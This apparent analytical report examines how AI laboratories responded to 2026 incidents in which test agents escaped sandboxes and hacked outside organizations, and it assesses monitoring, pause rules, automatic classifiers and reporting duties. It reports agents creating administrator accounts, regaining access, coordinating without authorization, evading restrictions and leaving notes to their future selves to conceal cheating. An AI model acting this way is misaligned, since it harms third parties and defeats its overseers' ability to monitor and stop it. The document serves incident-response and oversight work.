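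These incidents required both an open route and a model that would misuse it, so asking what each repair would prevent is more useful than arguing over which was the real cause. Closing the route protects outsiders from any model in that test. Better training also helps where an agent needs internet access to do its job. If Anthropic had looked only at network settings, it might not have reexamined how it trained Mythos 5. The company had trained two versions, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them, largely because employees found it more usable, and now considers that omission a mistake. It has not found a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

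Anthropic says it was overconfident early on because it wanted to disclose quickly. It was right to hurry, since the affected organizations needed to know, and it had already stopped the tests without waiting to understand the models' motives. But it could have published the same facts on July 30 and left open whether the models were at fault.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, and the UK institute is sharing its own transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. Three of its staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in October, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the risk report itself.

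For now, most of the evidence about these four incidents comes from the company that trained the models. Its admission that it misjudged them in July is fairly credible, because it reflects badly on the company. Its finding that newer models behave better calls for more caution. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were correct, the result can't show how they would act if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

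## What AI laboratories' response rules require, and how they fare against the evidence

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how they had changed their response to misbehaving models. OpenAI already had written procedures in its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which has a section on critical safety incidents that covers triage, response and external reporting. About a month later, on-call staff let the June 27 test run continue.

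### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's monitors check agents' chains of thought and actions for signs of problems such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. When a monitor flags something, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive".

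The rule shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to keep the agent running. It also limits how long the agent can keep working while staff diagnose the problem. On July 19, staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the runs after half an hour unless they could show that the alert was false.

OpenAI does not say how much certainty "conclusively" requires. By the reasoning behind action thresholds, the answer should depend on what a pause costs. In the earlier example of a $50,000 pause that might avert a $20 million loss, staff should let a run continue only if the chance of real trouble is below about 0.25%, so being 95% sure that an alert is false would not be enough.

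The August report lists all its measures under "changes made", but many were still plans. The table separates completed changes from plans for OpenAI and for Anthropic, whose measures date from August 31.

| Company | In force by the end of August 2026 | Planned or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chain-of-thought monitoring of training and tests for its most advanced models; paging at any hour; the 30-minute rule | Monitoring wherever a model uses tools; automatic shutdown if paged staff do not answer; a tool for halting tests across the company; severity triggers; named teams; decision rights |
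| Anthropic | Software that stops escape attempts in internal hacking tests and in higher-risk training; conditions for outside testers | An updated version for some training that is still paused; controls against accidentally running agents with weaker protections |

OpenAI's severity triggers will specify which behaviors staff must escalate. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. OpenAI will also specify who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart.

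### Anthropic's automatic stop

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If so, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so nobody has to make the first decision. However, it can stop only what it detects, and the post does not specify how quickly the person must respond or who may restart the task.

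Because the July incidents happened in a partner's tests, Anthropic also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to accept a set of practices. By default, tests should have no internet access, and testers should check this before each test. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision and report if it succeeds. During the test, a monitor given the limits of the exercise should end any run that breaks them.

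Google has said less about how its staff should respond. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes its security engineering chief, Heather Adkins, on three break-ins by Gemini models during tests in May. Adkins said her team had contacted the affected organizations and worked with its testing partner, Irregular, on changes to the tests. Her statement describes these repairs but gives no rule for responding to the next alert. Meta's models had similar incidents with the same partner.

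### Advice from outside the laboratories

A year before the Hugging Face intrusion, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the research organization RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found that the industry had no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, a gap that OpenAI is now trying to fill. They urged developers to write escalation protocols, practice them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They advised governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who disclose problems. OpenAI's plan includes the protocols, but its section on incident response does not mention practicing them.

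Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, notes that researchers have mostly studied how to prevent a loss of control over AI and written very little about what to do after one occurs. He proposes a framework for containing an uncontrolled AI and making society more resilient to it.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has proposed five warning levels above a normal baseline. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) bases them on seven signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources.

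| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs anywhere |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated cases in systems that people use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across deployments, or two signs together |
| 4, severe | Widespread cases, three or more signs in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
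| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

These levels would have been of little use to OpenAI's on-call staff. The June 27 activity took place in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. The attack on Hugging Face also began in a controlled test, but it damaged another company's live systems, which suggests Level 4. The lower levels depend on where a sign appears, but an agent that escapes from a test moves from one setting to another. The levels are better suited to tracking the overall risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 people may already be using such systems widely, and warn that AI systems may act too fast for people to contain them.

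### Duties to report

Companies must also report incidents to governments, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI binds the companies that have signed it, including OpenAI.

| Rule | Time to report | The clock starts when the company |
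|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers a critical safety incident |
| New York | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | becomes aware that its model was involved |

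Each reporting period starts only after the company has reached some conclusion, so a missed diagnosis also delays the report. OpenAI made the connection between its agents and the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, a week after it ended. The deadlines may even give a company a mild incentive to diagnose incidents slowly.

The definitions leave gaps too. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The July intrusion injured nobody, so it may not have qualified. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that lawmakers are using the term "loss of control" without a shared understanding of it.

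In another OpenAI incident, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible and that it had not disclosed the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident does not fit neatly into either of the EU code's categories of security breaches and serious harm.

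On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published a voluntary procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a case. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases will take longer.

### Stopping work before anyone knows the cause

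Evidence from outages and experiments is relevant to six choices that a laboratory has to make when it writes response rules. One is whether to contain a problem before diagnosing it. The case for containing it first is strong, because one action often works against several causes. Hugging Face's lockout and rebuild were right even though the company was wrong about who was behind the intrusion, and spraying for mosquitoes was right under either diagnosis of the New York outbreak.

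The best objection from security teams is that a partial lockout can warn a human intruder. This matters less when a laboratory pauses its own agent, because staff can freeze the run and keep its records. Someone who has hijacked the agent may not be able to tell the pause from a crash.

A pause can also contain less of an incident than it appears to. On July 19, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents, since stopped, had left on OpenAI's package server. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running the prototype's family of models by July 23, but found one more version on July 29. Staff are unlikely to be able to pause "the relevant activity" in half an hour if finding all of it takes more than a week, so pausing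 it that quickly depends heavily on the unfinished tool for halting tests.

Broad pauses are disruptive. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August, partly because an upcoming model showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In most cases, the 30-minute rule would require only pausing one test overnight, which is far less disruptive.

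### June 27 under the 30-minute rule

The June 27 alert might not start the 30-minute clock even now, because it came from a network monitoring tool and OpenAI presents the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring. But suppose it did, and that within half an hour staff traced the port sweep to ExploitGym, as they eventually did that day.

They would then have to decide whether the alert was a false positive. On-call engineers often close an alert once they know what caused it. If the staff had done the same, they would have closed this one with time to spare and let the run continue, as they did without the rule.

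Strictly, an alert is false only if the behavior it is meant to detect did not happen. The agents were using the package server to reach other machines, which their task did not call for, so the alert was true even with a correct explanation for it. On this reading, staff would have had to pause the run.

Any real escape from a hacking test such as ExploitGym will trace back to that test. If "it was only the hacking test" is enough to clear an alert, the rule will fail in the cases it was written for. Staff should instead use the half hour to find out whether the agent was allowed to do what it did.

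A pause that day would have come more than 24 hours before agents were first confirmed to have used their add-on programs to run commands on the package server, early on June 29. But it would have come too late to stop agents from creating the two administrator accounts the evening before. The planned severity triggers might have helped more. OpenAI's examples of these triggers include unauthorized coordination between agents, so the message board alone should have required escalation, however normal the scanning looked.

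### The load of false alarms

A rule that makes people pause work whenever they are unsure will cause many needless pauses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors page a laboratory's staff 1,000 times a year and that five of the pages concern an agent doing something seriously out of bounds. Staff clear 80% of the 995 false alarms within 30 minutes. They must pause work for the other 199 and for the five real cases, so only about one pause in 41 is needed.

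If each needless pause costs $50,000 and each necessary one saves $20 million, the rule costs about $10 million a year and saves $100 million. It would break even with one necessary pause every two years.

The result is different if the paused activity is a large training run. If a needless pause costs $1 million, responders need a probability of almost 5% to justify it, and one in 41 is about 2.5%. OpenAI's rule sets the same deadline in both situations. If a run can continue offline, disconnecting it may be a better first step than stopping it.

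The dollar figures also leave out how the alarms tire the staff who answer them. A thousand pages a year is nearly three a day, some at night and almost all false. Because of this fatigue, a laboratory can sometimes catch more real cases with a less sensitive monitor. Suppose tired staff wrongly clear 30% of the real alerts and so catch 3.5 of the five. A less sensitive monitor might miss one real case in 10 but page people half as often. If better-rested staff then wrongly cleared only 10% of the real alerts that reached them, they would catch about four.

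Anthropic reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated flags on flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. It doesn't attribute these mistakes to fatigue, but a person had to judge each flag, and by spring 2026 the company was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of its environments. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

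Staff could also give priority to alerts from agents stuck on tasks that no model has solved, where trouble is more likely. ExploitGym had 198 such tasks out of 898, and OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Better still, testers can remove impossible tasks beforehand, and Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable.

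Pressure to relax the rule will probably grow as memories of July fade, since 40 of every 41 pauses will look like mistakes. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". That position would be harder to defend after 200 needless pauses than it was two months after an intrusion. People could also weaken the rule without repealing it, by gradually reading "conclusively" as "probably".

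Rechecking a sample of dismissed alerts would be a weak safeguard. If staff dismiss 1.5 real cases a year and someone rechecks a tenth of all dismissals, that person will find a mistake about once every seven years. Planting realistic test alerts and counting how many the staff dismiss would reveal the problem much sooner.

### Naming AI misbehavior in advance

Responders give no probability to a cause they haven't listed, however well it fits the evidence. This is the best argument for listing AI misbehavior as a possible cause before an alert arrives. Hugging Face's staff recognized an AI agent partly because they had been expecting one. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it "initially understood" the intrusion "primarily as a security issue". Anthropic did not think to search its own tests until it saw OpenAI's disclosure.

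Adding misbehaving agents to a list of possible causes takes almost no effort, but it may lead people to suspect them too often, much as recent floods of hostile traffic led Cloudflare's engineers to suspect another one. The entry also has to describe the right kind of agent. Hugging Face expected a hostile person to be behind the agent it found, but there wasn't one.

A list of modest, specific behaviors that an engineer can look for in a log would help responders more than the phrase "rogue AI". The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September are a good start. As Fried and Sabin describe them, models uploaded files to public websites to get around a restriction, searched public code for exposed passwords, and left instructions telling their future selves to cover up cheating.

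On June 27, though, the staff already knew that agents were responsible. They needed an entry for that kind of event, with an instruction to call the people who train the model.

### A test agreed beforehand

Responders can check whether an agent caused an alert by making the same comparison as Alibaba's engineers, using network records the agent could not have altered.

Responders need a separate test for whether the agent was allowed to act as it did, which requires written limits. In Anthropic's four incidents, none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It wants these phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" may be false. With limits like these, responders could have determined within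 minutes on June 27 whether the agent was allowed to act as it did. ExploitGym's instructions already told each agent to use one specified security hole.

This requires someone to write accurate limits for hundreds of tasks and keep them up to date. The main objection is that a test written in advance covers only behavior that someone anticipated. An agent can do harm while staying within badly drawn limits, and it may also exceed them only because the test's target has gone offline. In the second case, responders should still stop the run, and can work out later whether the model or the test was at fault.

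### Signals that repeat

Repeated trouble has often revealed a wrong diagnosis, as it did at Alibaba, Petro Rabigh and Roblox. OpenAI's staff saw trouble involving the package server in May, on June 27 and on July 5, but different people saw it each time. A rule that sent the second or third case to a single owner might have brought the message board to the attention of the leaders who approved the restart. None of the triggers OpenAI has described depends on repetition.

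A simple rule to escalate a service's second alert in a month would fail. If 1,000 alerts a year were spread evenly over 20 shared services, each service would have about four a month, so the rule would apply to almost every service. Ordinary faults also tend to recur quickly, as they did at Microsoft's email service, so repetition alone is poor evidence that an agent is responsible.

When a problem returns after a repair that should have ended it, that is evidence against the diagnosis behind the repair, which makes escalation easier to justify. After the July 5 break-in, any sign that agents were reaching the internet through the rebuilt server should have gone straight to the people who had approved it. But someone had to be watching for such signs, and OpenAI had added no monitoring.

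### Someone else's power to stop the work

The main reason to let someone who isn't working on the diagnosis stop the work is that people busy with a diagnosis have trouble noticing when they are fixated on it. The zoo pathologist who saw the contradiction in the New York outbreak had no power to stop the work. No study has tested whether giving an outsider this power improves the response to an outage, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for early containment.

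Bringing in an outsider also takes time and causes friction. The people diagnosing the problem have to brief the outsider, who may stop the wrong thing if they know little about the system. The stronger objection is that an outsider can't help if nobody has told them what is happening. On June 27, a person with full authority to stop the run might never have heard about the pivot.

Under OpenAI's rule, the safety, security and research staff whom the system pages can end an experiment, but the research staff may include people who want the test finished. According to Fried and Sabin, employees can appeal to senior leaders if managers overrule them about publishing an incident, but such an appeal would not stop a run. Automatic shutdown partly solves this problem because nobody can prevent it by arguing for the run to continue. OpenAI is building automatic shutdown for cases in which nobody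 answers a page, and Anthropic's classifier already ends some tasks automatically.

An outsider's veto would be most useful over restarts. Work has already stopped by then, so there is time to explain the situation to the outsider, and waiting another day usually does little harm. The attack on Hugging Face came from runs that began after OpenAI's July 7 restart. OpenAI includes approval of restarts among the decision rights it plans to clarify, but doesn't say whether the approver must be independent of the team that made the repair.

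### Warning other organizations early

AI laboratories can share a weakness without knowing it. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) reports that the same defects in a testing environment had also affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google's three incidents happened in May. In one, the Gemini model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in public. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the laboratories in late July. If someone had noticed the first incident and warned Irregular's other clients that the tests had a live internet connection, they could have checked their own tests within a day, which is how quickly Anthropic found three incidents once it started looking.

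OpenAI and Hugging Face also lost time by not comparing details such as the name of OpenAI's package server, a name only OpenAI would have recognized as important.

Sharing too early can spread mistakes. The Illinois fusion center's report about a water pump reached Congress and the press before anyone had checked it. Sharing also creates legal risk, and publishing technical details could show a real attacker what the investigators know. Responders can limit these dangers by privately sending details the recipient can search for, such as server names, account names and internet addresses, and by leaving out any theory about who is responsible.

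OpenAI's disclosure procedure does not meet this need. If staff had flagged the June 27 finding and put it on the 12-business-day track, the public report would have been due in mid-July, after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. The procedure allows an earlier initial notice, but that notice is meant for the public. A company whose systems are under attack needs a phone call the same day, and responders can call before they know whether they are right.
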